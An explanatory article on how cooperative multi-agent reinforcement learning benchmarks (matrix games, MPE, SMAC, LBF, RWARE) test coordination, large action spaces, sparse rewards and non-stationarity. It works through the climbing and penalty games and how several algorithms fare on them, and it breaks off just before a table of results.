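# Benchmarking challenges in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: coordination, large action spaces, sparse rewards and non-stationarity

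## Cooperative benchmarks and the difficulty each is said to test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents in the same environment. In cooperative MARL, all the agents receive one shared reward for how the team performs. Researchers cite self-driving cars, drones and network traffic routing as examples of such problems, but they compare their algorithms mostly in games and small simulations.

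In this field, an environment is a simulator, and a scenario is one configured task in it, with a particular map, team and reward. Many papers call a scenario a "task". A benchmark is a set of scenarios used to compare algorithms, and the usual score is the return, the reward that a team collects over one episode.

A high return is evidence that an algorithm can handle whatever makes a scenario hard, but it is often unclear what that is. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 scenarios and named one main difficulty for each environment. These labels help researchers choose where to test a new method, such as one designed for sparse rewards. Whether the labels are accurate depends on what the agents observe, what actions they can take and what rewards they receive in each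 scenario.

### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model of a cooperative problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The world has a state that agents may not see in full. At each timestep, all agents act simultaneously, each choosing an action based only on what it has observed. Their combined actions, called the joint action, move the world to a new state. Each agent then gets its own new observation, and the team gets a single reward. An agent learns what its teammates saw or did only if its own observation includes that information.

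Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formal version as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, where

- I is the set of n agents;
- S is the set of states, with a probability distribution b₀ over starting states;
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, so that a joint action **a** takes one action from each agent's set;
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into state s′;
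- R(s, **a**) is the reward that the whole team receives;
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive;
- O is the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to;
- H is the horizon, the number of timesteps in an episode;
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

A policy πᵢ is agent i's rule for choosing actions. The aim is to find the set of policies, one per agent, that maximises the expected return

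E [ R(s₀, **a**₀) + γ R(s₁, **a**₁) + γ² R(s₂, **a**₂) + … ].

Each agent's policy may use only that agent's own history of observations and actions. A memory-based policy uses this history, while a reactive policy uses only the current observation. Amato warns that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse, because the current observation may omit something the agent saw ten timesteps earlier and still needs.

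Policies that depend on observation histories are hard to search because there are so many possible histories. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. Over three timesteps, an agent can face seven different observation histories (one empty, two of length one, four of length two). It therefore has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and the pair has 128² = 16,384. Over five timesteps, the pair has 2⁶², more than four quintillion. Real algorithms do not search through every policy, but solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly still takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas the problem for a single agent that sees the full state can be solved in polynomial time.

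Full observability also makes the cooperative problem much easier, because agents that all see the whole state can each carry out their part of the same team plan. A scenario that hides only a little information, none of which the agents need, still fits the definition of a Dec-POMDP, but it may have very little of what makes Dec-POMDPs hard.

### How the algorithms learn

Most of the algorithms rest on one of two single-agent methods. The first is Q-learning. A Q-value estimates the return that follows if an agent takes action a after history h, and after each step the algorithm nudges the estimate towards what actually happened:

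Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ].

Here r is the reward just received, h′ is the history one step later, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and α sets the size of the update. The agent then mostly picks the action with the highest Q-value. The second method, actor-critic learning, trains two neural networks. The actor assigns a probability to each action, and the critic estimates the expected return. When an action leads to a higher return than the critic estimated, the actor is updated to make that action more probable.

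Independent learning applies these methods to each agent separately and treats the teammates as part of the environment. Independent Q-learning (IQL) does this with Q-values, and independent advantage actor-critic (IA2C) with an actor and a critic per agent. Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) has the same architecture as IA2C but limits each update. Its training objective gives no benefit for moving the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1. This allows IPPO to make several updates from one batch of experience, where IA2C makes one. IQL stores old episodes and keeps learning from them after the teammates have changed their behaviour.

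Methods with centralised critics are a form of centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), in which agents share information during training but act on local observations afterwards. The critic is needed only during training, to evaluate actions, so it can use the full state or every agent's observations. Multi-agent advantage actor-critic (MAA2C) is IA2C with a centralised critic, and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) is IPPO with one. The algorithms in each pair differ in little else, which makes them convenient for testing the effect of centralising the critic.

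Value decomposition is the CTDE approach for Q-values. The team gets only one reward, so the algorithm builds the team's Q-value out of one estimate per agent and trains them all against the shared reward. Value decomposition networks (VDN) simply add them up:

Q(**h**, **a**) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixer, whose weights cannot be negative. If one agent's estimate rises, the team's estimate cannot fall, so the actions that each agent estimates are best also form the joint action with the highest team estimate. This constraint also limits what QMIX can represent. According to Amato, the factorisation should fail when one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same timestep.

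The boundary between the families is not always clear. Most implementations use parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same network weights, usually with an agent label as extra input. Sharing weights is a kind of centralised training, so Amato counts the usual version of IPPO as a CTDE method, whereas Papoudakis and colleagues list it under independent learning. They also tested MADDPG and COMA, two older methods with centralised critics.

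### What agents see, do and earn

The simplest scenarios in the comparison are matrix games for two agents. Each agent picks one of three actions, and a table gives the team's reward, with no environment to move around in. In the climbing game, for example, agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 chooses the column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
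| Row 3 | 11 | −30 | 0 |

In the climbing game, the best joint action gives a reward of 11, but if only one agent plays its part, the team can receive −30. Agents can get stuck at the joint action that gives 7, a sub-optimal equilibrium that neither can improve on alone. In the penalty game, two joint actions give 10 and a third gives 2. If the agents aim for different 10s, they receive a penalty k, which Papoudakis and colleagues set at values from 0 down to −100. Each episode repeats the same game 25 times, and the agents see the same uninformative observation throughout.

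The Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE) put agents on a flat plane with a few landmarks. Each agent observes a short list of numbers, such as the relative positions of the other agents and the landmarks, and usually has five actions: stay put or move in one of four directions. Agents receive a reward at every timestep. In Spread, three agents must cover three landmarks, and the reward decreases as the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent grows and with every collision. In Speaker-Listener, a speaker that cannot move sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of three signals to a listener, which can move but does not know the goal. The reward is the negative distance between the listener and the goal.

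The other two MPE scenarios began as competitive games. In Adversary, two agents know which landmark is the goal and try to stay near it without revealing it to an opponent, so their best strategy is to cover both landmarks. In Predator-Prey, three agents chase a faster one and earn reward by colliding with it. Papoudakis and colleagues made both games cooperative by giving the opponent a fixed, pretrained policy, so that only the teammates were still learning.

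The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), introduced by Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) in a paper of the same name, is the best known of these benchmarks. It consists of 14 battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, without the game's economy or army building. Each agent controls a single unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. An agent sees the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every unit within a radius of nine, and cannot tell a teammate beyond that radius from a dead one. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a radius of six; healers heal an ally instead of attacking. Depending on the scenario, an agent has between 7 and 70 actions. The default reward is dense, with points for damage, kills and victory. SMAC also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

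In Level-Based Foraging (LBF), agents move around a grid and collect food. Every agent and food item has a level, and agents can lift an item together only if they all stand next to it, try to lift it at the same time, and have levels that add up to at least the item's. An agent has six actions (wait, four moves and pick up) and sees either the whole grid or a 5 × 5 square around itself. Agents are rewarded only for lifting food, in proportion to its level, and the rewards for clearing the grid total 1. Some scenarios contain items that one agent can lift alone, while the "cooperative" variant requires every agent for every item.

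The Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE) is also a grid, where robots fetch shelves. A robot can turn left or right, drive forward, or load and unload. It sees only the 3 × 3 square around it, and while it carries a shelf it must keep to the corridors. The reward is 1 for each requested shelf that reaches the goal and 0 for everything else. The robot must then return the shelf to an empty storage space before it can fetch another, so long stretches pass without any reward.

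*Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, an overview from the group behind LBF and RWARE, lists RWARE as having individual rewards and LBF as allowing several kinds of reward. Papoudakis and colleagues used a shared reward in every scenario. According to the overview, map size and the number of open requests change how rare a reward is in RWARE. The preset maps range from 10 × 11 to 16 × 29 squares. The number of open requests normally equals the number of robots, but it doubles in the "easy" version and halves in the "hard" one.

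Four other environments turn up often in the literature:

- Overcooked is a kitchen game in which cooks share the work of preparing and serving dishes; in the standard version every agent sees everything.
- Hanabi is a card game for two to five players. Each player sees the others' cards but not their own, and the team has to pass on the missing information through its moves.
- Google Research Football simulates a football match with chance events. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, note that its multi-agent version shows players the full state, which makes coordination simpler.
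- Multi-agent MuJoCo splits the joints of a simulated robot body between agents, whose actions are continuous forces instead of choices from a list. MaBrax does the same in a faster simulator, Brax.

### The labels and where they come from

Papoudakis and colleagues summed up their environments as follows.

| Environment | Main difficulty | Team size | Reward | What each agent can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
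| Matrix games | Sub-optimal equilibria | 2 | Dense | The whole state |
| MPE | Non-stationarity | 2 or 3 | Dense | All or part of the state, depending on the scenario |
| SMAC | Large action space | 2 to 10 | Dense | Part of the state |
| LBF | Coordination | 2 to 4 | Sparse, but less so than in RWARE | All or part of the state, depending on the scenario |
| RWARE | Sparse reward | 2 to 4 | Sparse | Part of the state |

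The column of main difficulties is a judgement. The paper introduces it with "We believe" and does not measure how much of each difficulty an environment contains. The judgement is informed, since the same team built LBF and RWARE, but their own descriptions make the labels less distinct. They write that the MPE scenarios emphasise coordination, which is LBF's label. They justify MPE's own label, non-stationarity, by how strongly the reward depends on the joint action, which is an equally good reason to label it coordination. They describe both LBF and RWARE as hard exploration problems with sparse rewards and a need for cooperation. For SMAC, they mention the large action space second, after the difficulty of estimating how good a situation is when much of it is out of sight.

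Samvelyan and colleagues also list several difficulties for SMAC, including non-stationarity, working out which agent deserves credit for a reward, and representing the value of joint actions. Other difficulties are specific to certain scenarios. In 2c_vs_64zg, two agents face 64 enemies and therefore have far more actions than agents elsewhere in the benchmark. In 3s_vs_5z, three agents have to lead five stronger enemies around the map for at least 100 timesteps, which delays the reward. For the hardest scenarios, they suspected that exploration was the bottleneck. By this account, the difficulty depends more on the scenario than on the environment, so a single label for all of SMAC can only be approximate.

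### Hiding and exaggerating a difficulty

The labels cover four difficulties. Coordination is the problem of choosing compatible actions when no agent knows what the others will do; the sub-optimal equilibria of the matrix games are one form of it. An action space is large when each agent, or the team jointly, has so many actions that learners can try only a small share of them. Rewards are sparse when an untrained team may go many episodes without one. Non-stationarity means that, from one agent's viewpoint, the environment changes during training because its teammates are also learning.

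A team can sometimes earn a high return in a scenario without overcoming the difficulty it is said to test. After auditing 37 scenarios from MPE, Overcooked, Hanabi, MaBrax and a remake of SMAC, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) warned in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that high returns can mask a failure to learn the underlying coordination problem. The clearest case is partial observability in SMAC. Ellis and colleagues trained agents that saw only the timestep and their own label, and these agents still won often in many scenarios, so those scenarios do not test how well agents deal with hidden information.

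The table gives a large action space as SMAC's main difficulty, but 2s_vs_1sc, one of the five SMAC scenarios that Papoudakis and colleagues chose, has fewer joint actions than several scenarios in LBF, which the table labels "coordination". An agent in SMAC has six basic actions plus one attack per enemy, which matches the published range of 7 to 70. In 2s_vs_1sc, two agents fight one enemy, so each has seven actions and the pair has 49 joint actions. Four agents in LBF, with six actions each, have 1,296.

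The size of an action space also depends on whether one counts actions per agent or joint actions. The scenario 2c_vs_64zg has the most actions per agent in SMAC, 70, but with two agents it has only 4,900 joint actions. In 3s5z, eight agents have 14 actions each, which gives about 1.5 billion joint actions. Papoudakis and colleagues included 3s5z and left out 2c_vs_64zg, so their results are much more relevant to large joint action spaces than to large numbers of actions per agent.

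Conversely, a scenario can exaggerate a difficulty, either because its settings make that difficulty far more severe than the task requires or because a low return attributed to it has another cause. In RWARE, for example, fewer requests on a larger map make rewards much rarer, although the robots' job has not changed. The LBF variant in which every item needs every agent illustrates the second problem. Papoudakis and colleagues could not get any algorithm to learn it with three or more agents, and their seven LBF scenarios include it only for teams of two. They explain that many agents must coordinate before the team earns any reward. The failure therefore involves sparse rewards as well as coordination, the difficulty listed in the table, and the returns alone cannot separate the two.

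## What theory and small games show about each difficulty

A matrix game is small enough for a person to work out on paper why a team fails. The climbing game has only nine joint actions and gives a reward at every step, and the agents can observe everything they need. Large action spaces, sparse rewards and partial observability therefore cannot explain a low return in this game. The remaining explanations are coordination and the non-stationarity that arises whenever several agents learn together.

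### Coordination in the climbing game

Suppose neither agent has learned anything yet, so each picks one of its three actions at random. The averages below show what each action seems to be worth at that stage.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| Row 3 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Column average | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

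Row 3 contains the best payoff in the game, 11, but it averages −6.33 against a random partner, who is as likely to produce −30 as 11. Row 1 looks far better to agent 1. Agent 2 prefers column 3. Column 1, its half of the best joint action, looks worst to it. So the pair starts at row 1 and column 3, for a payoff of 5.

From there, agent 2 can raise the reward to 6 by moving to column 2 while agent 1 stays on row 1. Agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by moving to row 2. They stop there because any change by one agent alone lowers the reward. To reach 11, both would have to switch at the same time. Over the 25 steps of an episode, the team collects 175 instead of 275.

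Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced this game and observed simple Q-learners move from a payoff of 5 to 6 to 7. They argued that if such learners keep trying every action while their learning rate and exploration gradually fall, they almost surely reach an equilibrium, though it is not guaranteed to be the best one.

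They also tested "joint-action learners", which see what their partner does and learn a separate value for every cell of the table. These agents did not do much better, so ignorance of the payoffs is not the main problem. An agent may know that one cell has a payoff of 11, but it still chooses its action by averaging over what its partner has been doing.

Exploration makes the trap worse. Assume that an agent that departs from its usual action picks either of the other two with equal probability. Agent 2's move from 5 to 6 then raises its expected payoff only if agent 1 leaves row 1 less than 8% of the time, since column 2 combined with row 3 gives −30. Agent 1's move from 6 to 7 raises its expected payoff only if agent 2 leaves column 2 less than about 5% of the time. Row 3 becomes agent 1's best choice only when agent 2 plays column 1 at least 65% of the time. The agents can therefore reach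 7 only if they explore very little, and by then they will hardly ever try row 3 and column 1 together, the combination that gives 11.

Different algorithms stop at different points on this path. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that both methods it compared settled on the pair of actions that look best against a random partner, which pays 5 in the standard game. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists a return of 150, or 6 per step, for the policy-gradient method HATRPO. In the comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues, MAA2C and MAPPO, which use a centralised critic, scored exactly 175, the same as IA2C and IPPO, which don't use one.

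The other five algorithms averaged between 170 and 195. IQL had the highest average, 195, and COMA had 185, so at least one run of each must have found the 11 some of the time. VDN and QMIX averaged 175 with intervals of about 55 either way, so their runs also had different results. Five runs per algorithm are too few to rank the methods by these averages, but none of the nine found the optimum reliably.

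### Relative overgeneralisation

Claus and Boutilier described the cause, which Wiegand later named relative overgeneralisation in 2004 work on coevolutionary algorithms. These algorithms evolve the parts of a solution separately and score each part by how well it combines with the others. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) defines relative overgeneralisation as a preference for a suboptimal equilibrium over the optimal one because each agent's part of the suboptimal equilibrium does better when its teammates act arbitrarily.

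The effect can occur without large penalties. In one of Wei and Luke's examples, the rows are (10, 0, 0), (0, 5, 6) and (0, 6, 7). No payoff is negative, but the first row averages 3.33 and the last 4.33, so agents that judge actions by their average payoffs drift towards 7 and miss the 10. With two agents, the effect requires at least three actions each. Wei and Luke suggest that researchers overlooked it for so long partly because their usual test problems had too few actions to produce it.

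The strength of the trap depends on the payoffs. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a milder game, in which action A pays 3 if both agents choose it and −6 if only one does. A becomes the better choice once the partner picks it more than 40% of the time. A random partner picks it 1/3 of the time, so the agents start just below this threshold. In the climbing game, the threshold is 65%.

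Value decomposition does not remove the averaging. VDN estimates the value of a joint action by adding one estimate per agent. If all nine cells of the climbing game appear equally often in the data, its best fit for each cell is the row average plus the column average minus the overall average of −3.44. This gives −9.22 for the best joint action, whose true payoff is 11, and 8.78 for the joint action whose true payoff is 5. VDN therefore ranks the optimum near the bottom in this setting, even though it trains on the team's reward and all agents' actions.

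One remedy is to judge an action by its best outcome. The row maxima in the climbing game are 6, 7 and 11, so an optimistic agent 1 picks row 3, and an optimistic agent 2 picks column 1 for the same reason. Zhao and colleagues adapted this idea to MAPPO, which normally makes an action less probable when its outcome falls short of the critic's estimate. Their version ignores those outcomes, so an agent no longer learns to avoid an action because its partner's choice led to a poor result. This change alone raised MAPPO's return on the climbing game from 175 to 275.

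MAVEN and NA-MAPPO, two methods designed to make agents explore more, stayed at 175 in the same tests. That makes sense because the game has only nine joint actions, so even a random pair of agents finds the best one easily, playing it once every nine steps on average. The difficulty is that the −30 payoffs outweigh its reward.

Optimistic learners can be misled by random rewards. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, describe a version of the game in which the 7 is replaced by an equal chance of 14 or 0. The average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only the best outcome prefers the 14 to the 11. An optimistic method could therefore solve the standard climbing game, which has no random rewards, and still fail in a scenario with chance events. Wei and Luke's compromise is "lenient" learning, which starts by judging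 actions by their best results and gradually shifts to averages as the teammates become more competent.

### The penalty game as a switch

The rows of the penalty game's payoff matrix are (k, 0, 10), (0, 2, 0) and (10, 0, k), with k ≤ 0. Against a random partner, each outer action averages (k + 10)/3 and the middle action averages 2/3, so the outer actions have the higher average only if k is above −8. Below that, each agent prefers the safe middle action, and the pair reaches an equilibrium with a payoff of 2.

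The results of Papoudakis and colleagues fall on both sides of this line. All nine algorithms earned about 250, the maximum, when k was 0, but only about 50, or 2 per step, when k was −25, −50, −75 or −100. The five versions have the same number of agents, actions, observations and best possible return, so changing k alone causes the difficulty.

The version with k = 0 still has two equally good joint actions, and the agents receive no reward if they aim for different ones. Matignon and colleagues call this the Pareto-selection problem. Claus and Boutilier studied a simpler case with two actions each, in which the reward is 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise. Their independent learners soon agreed, reaching each solution in about half of the trials. These learners and, at k = 0, all nine modern algorithms easily agreed on an arbitrary convention, but the modern algorithms failed when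 trying to coordinate was risky.

Papoudakis and colleagues tested no value between 0 and −25, so their results don't show whether the change is abrupt. Claus and Boutilier varied k more finely and found that the probability of reaching an optimum rose as k approached zero. At k = −10, just past the threshold, their joint-action learners with ordinary exploration sometimes reached a payoff of 10 and sometimes only 2. When the actions' average payoffs are close, random early experience can still lead a team to the optimum. From −25 down, the safe action's average payoff is so much higher that making k more negative no longer changes the score, so the four versions are effectively the same test.

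Zhao and colleagues' optimistic version of MAPPO earned 250 at every k. They also tested Push-Box, a task in which agents have to push a box together, with an added penalty for failing to push at the same time. Ordinary MAPPO earned 0 and the optimistic version earned 1.6, the best possible return. In their other experiments, mostly in multi-agent MuJoCo and Overcooked, the optimistic method beat strong competitors on many tasks, and they suspect that some of these contain subtle forms of relative overgeneralisation. This is weaker evidence than the matrix games provide, because the simulated robot tasks have no known payoff table and ignoring negative signals could help for other reasons.

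### Non-stationarity

Suppose that every agent sees the full state. From agent i's viewpoint, the probability that its action aᵢ leads from state s to state s′ is then an average over everything its teammates might do:

Tᵢ(s, aᵢ, s′) = Σ T(s, **a**, s′) · Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s).

The sum runs over all combinations of the teammates' actions, and the product multiplies the probabilities that each teammate j picks its action in that combination. Replacing T with R gives agent i's expected reward. When agents see only part of the state, each teammate's action depends on its own history, so the average has to cover those histories too.

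The simulator's rules, T and R, stay fixed throughout training, but the policies πⱼ change with every update, and Tᵢ changes with them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent's expected return can therefore rise or fall when the others update their policies, even if its own stays the same. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Pritz and Leung, 2025) points out that this removes the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms, which assume a fixed environment.

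The climbing game has only one state, so only the expected reward of each action can drift. Row 3 is worth −6.33 against a random partner and 11 against a partner that always plays column 1. Relative overgeneralisation can occur without this drift. If the partner stayed random forever, agent 1 would estimate every row accurately and still choose row 1. Non-stationarity is a separate problem, because an estimate that is accurate when the agent makes it can be wrong a thousand steps later.

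A replay buffer, the store of old experience that IQL learns from, prolongs such errors. Suppose that agent 2 has switched from random play to always playing column 1. Row 3 now yields a reward of 11 and row 1 yields 0. If agent 1 averages over a buffer in which 60% of the experience dates from the random period, it values row 3 at 0.6 and row 1 at 2.2, so it keeps choosing row 1. The ranking flips only when the share of old experience falls below about 52%. By then agent 2, which has been receiving 0 from column 1, may have switched to another column.

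Papoudakis and colleagues give this as a reason why IQL should struggle when agents depend heavily on each other's current behaviour. Their climbing-game results do not show this effect. IQL had the highest average, while IA2C and IPPO, which learn only from fresh experience, stayed at 175. Fresh data corrects outdated estimates, but it does not make row 3 attractive while the partner rarely plays column 1.

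Exploration adds a further disturbance. If each of n agents tries a random action with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them does so on a given step is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ,

a quantity that Matignon and colleagues call global exploration. At ε = 10%, it is 19% for two agents and 57% for eight. An agent that sees the team's reward drop cannot tell whether a teammate has changed its policy, is briefly experimenting, or has been unlucky. If it adapts to an experiment as though it were a lasting change, it disturbs the others in turn.

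Some methods replace the drifting average with a fixed target. Pritz and Leung build on the I2Q algorithm, which learns from "ideal" transition probabilities, the ones that would hold if every teammate already acted optimally. These probabilities do not change during training, and Q-learning on them leads each agent to its own optimal policy if the environment is deterministic. In the climbing game, the same assumption gives the row values 6, 7 and 11, as optimism does. Because the assumption removes both the drift and the overgeneralisation, we cannot tell from an algorithm's success with it which of the two had limited the team.

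The formula also shows why non-stationarity is hard to separate from coordination. If T and R did not depend on what the teammates do, the average would be the same for every πⱼ and would not drift. Every benchmark scenario with several learning agents that affect one another therefore has some drift, and environments can differ only in how much. In the penalty game, for example, the value of an outer action can lie anywhere between k and 10, depending on the partner, so a more negative k makes coordination riskier and also increases the possible drift.

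### Large action spaces and sparse rewards

If agent 1 has |A₁| actions and agent 2 has |A₂|, every action of the first can occur with every action of the second, which makes |A₁| × |A₂| joint actions. Each further agent multiplies the total again. With n agents that have |A| actions each, there are

|A|ⁿ

joint actions. Independent learners avoid this growth, because each stores values only for its own actions. Matignon and colleagues compare the two for seven agents with six actions: independent Q-learners need 42 values per state, and joint-action learners need 6⁷ = 279,936. The cost of the saving is that each of the 42 values is an average over whatever the other six agents happen to do, which is the averaging that goes wrong in the climbing game.

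A large joint action space can also distort the values that an algorithm learns. Q-learning repeatedly takes the maximum of its estimated values, which tends to be too high when there are many noisy estimates. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *QSIM* that, for n agents with |A| actions each, the average overestimate is at most σ√(2n ln|A|) if every joint action's estimate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. This bound grows with the square root of the number of agents, so it doubles between two agents and eight, while the number of joint actions with six choices each grows from 36 to about 1.7 million. By this measure, exponential growth in the action space has a fairly modest effect. However, the independence assumption is doubtful for VDN and QMIX, which build all their joint estimates from the same few networks, and an upper bound does not show how large the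 error is in practice.

The count matters far more when the team must choose one particular joint action to earn any reward. In LBF's cooperative variant, for example, collecting any item requires every agent. Suppose two untrained agents are standing next to some food and each chooses uniformly among its six actions. The probability that both try to load it on a given step is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. With three agents, it is 1/216.

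Even those figures assume that the agents are already next to the food, and random agents soon wander off. Four of the six actions are moves. If moving toward the food's square keeps an agent in place and the other three moves take it away from the food, the agent has a 50% chance of still being next to the food one step later. The chance of loading the food before any agent wanders off is then about 1 in 28 for two agents and 1 in 190 for three.

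The agents also have to reach the item, so the last column of the table multiplies the chance that all of them are next to it by the chance that all of them load. This is a rough estimate for agents scattered at random over an 8 × 8 grid with one item away from the walls.

| Agents | Joint actions | All load, if in position | All in position and load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 12,000 |
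| 3 | 216 | 1 in 216 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 4 | 1,296 | 1 in 1,296 | 1 in 770 million |

In LBF, Papoudakis and colleagues trained algorithms with replay buffers for two million timesteps and the others for 20 million. Their results include the cooperative variant only for pairs, and most of the nine algorithms solved it. Over two million steps of random play, a pair would collect about 170 rewards and a team of three would expect about one. Adding a third agent would therefore make the reward almost 200 times rarer, even with the same items, grid and six actions. The requirement to coordinate makes the reward sparse here, and the number of joint actions determines how sparse.

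If a reward required one exact sequence of L joint actions, n agents acting at random would produce it with probability 1/|A|ⁿᴸ, so adding steps lowers the probability in the same way as adding agents. For two agents with six actions each and a sequence of five steps, the probability is about 1 in 60 million. This is a worst case, because real scenarios usually accept many different sequences.

In LBF, agents have trouble learning to lift heavy items together because they rarely see it succeed. A lone attempt earns nothing and wastes a step, but it carries no penalty like the −30 that discourages agents from choosing the right action in the climbing game. When some items are light enough for one agent to lift, there is also a safe alternative. Papoudakis and colleagues note that walking to food and trying to pick it up is a reasonable policy that is hard to improve on, which gives it a role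 like that of the middle action in the penalty game.

Extra exploration did not help in the climbing game, but it can help when the best outcome is rare. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a test with a broad region of tempting, suboptimal rewards and a small spike where the reward is 12. In the hardest setting, the spike covers 0.013% of the agents' combined positions. The method gives agents a bonus for reaching combinations of positions they have rarely visited, and it performed well on average even in that setting. Rewarding each agent for visiting positions that were new to that agent, regardless of where the others were, also helped QMIX find the spike more often, but the paper concludes that exploring combinations is crucial.

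In larger versions of the climbing game, the best joint action is rare and the individual actions that make it up also have low average rewards. *MESA* (2024) analyses a family of these games in which the reward depends on how many players choose a particular action u. With two players and U actions each, both players choose u in only one joint action. Neither chooses it in (U − 1)² joint actions, which is 4 out of 9 when U is 3 and 81 out of 100 when U is 10. According to *MESA*, uniform exploration is inefficient because this set of suboptimal equilibria is so large.

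*Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) increased the number of agents instead. In its climbing game, one action gives a high reward only if every agent chooses it. There were too many joint actions for a network to learn a separate value for each in the available training time. Networks that split the value into smaller parts ranked the suboptimal actions correctly, but all except one got the optimum's value wrong, and one of them gave it a large negative value. Splitting the value made the large action space manageable but brought back relative overgeneralisation.

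### What worst-case complexity implies

Finding an optimal joint policy for cooperating agents in a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete when posed as a yes-or-no problem, which asks whether some joint policy achieves at least a given expected return. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" in exponential time, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. No algorithm can solve this problem for every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, and the proof does not rely on conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

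Hidden information is only part of the reason. Tessera and colleagues note that the worst case is equally hard for Dec-MDPs, in which the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state. Requiring each agent to act on only its own observations is enough to make the problem this hard.

The theorem describes how the effort grows in the worst case over all possible Dec-POMDPs, but a single benchmark scenario may have structure that makes it easy. For example, if ten agents each have six actions, and each agent adds 1 to the team's reward by pressing its own button, there are about 60 million joint actions. Yet each agent's best action is the same whatever the others do, so ten independent learners storing six values each can solve the task. Tessera and colleagues make the general point that worst-case hardness need not make a particular benchmark difficult in practice.

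The climbing game, by contrast, is trivial as an optimisation problem, since anyone with the table can find the largest of its nine numbers, yet none of the nine algorithms in the comparison solved it reliably. The theorem concerns computing an optimal plan from a complete description of the problem, which learning agents don't have. They choose which experience to collect while their teammates are changing, and they can settle on a poor solution even when the problem is easy to solve on paper. The theorem also doesn't limit how close to the optimum a team can get in a given scenario, and most benchmarks require only a high return.

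No method can efficiently find the optimum in every Dec-POMDP. Any algorithm that works well on a benchmark must therefore be benefiting from particular features of that benchmark's scenarios, such as rewards that can be divided cleanly among agents or observations that contain the information each agent needs.

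## Comparing algorithms across environments

Unlike the climbing game, a simulated warehouse or battle has no payoff table that a person could work through, so researchers run several algorithms in several environments and look for patterns in the scores. If an environment is correctly labelled as testing a particular difficulty, such as sparse rewards, algorithms that handle that difficulty badly should score badly there, and scenarios with more of it should be harder.

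### The design of the 2020 comparison

The comparison by Papoudakis and colleagues is the historical baseline for this approach. It covers 25 scenarios: six matrix games, four scenarios from MPE, five from SMAC, seven from LBF and three from RWARE. Each of the nine algorithms trained on each scenario five times, with different random seeds. Outside the matrix games, each run was tested 41 times during training, over 100 episodes each time. The main score is found by averaging the returns of the five runs at each test and taking the highest average.

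Every algorithm has hyperparameters, settings that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the width of the networks. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned them on one scenario per environment: Speaker-Listener in MPE, 3s5z in SMAC, a 15 × 15 grid with three agents and five items in LBF, and the "tiny" warehouse with four robots in RWARE. They tried each combination with three seeds and used the best one in the environment's other scenarios. In SMAC they searched fewer combinations to save computation. An algorithm that needs different settings in different scenarios therefore looks weaker than it is in every scenario except the tuned one.

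The algorithms also had different amounts of experience. The off-policy algorithms, which use a replay buffer (IQL, MADDPG, VDN and QMIX), trained for two million timesteps in MPE and LBF and four million in SMAC and RWARE. The on-policy algorithms, which do not (IA2C, IPPO, COMA, MAA2C and MAPPO), trained for ten times as many timesteps. Papoudakis and colleagues call this fair because on-policy methods need more samples but are not generally slower if the simulator is fast. When rewards are sparse, however, the on-policy algorithms also get ten times as many chances to find one.

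### The labels against the scores

The table gives the mean returns for all the RWARE and MPE scenarios and four of the seven LBF scenarios, with parameter sharing.

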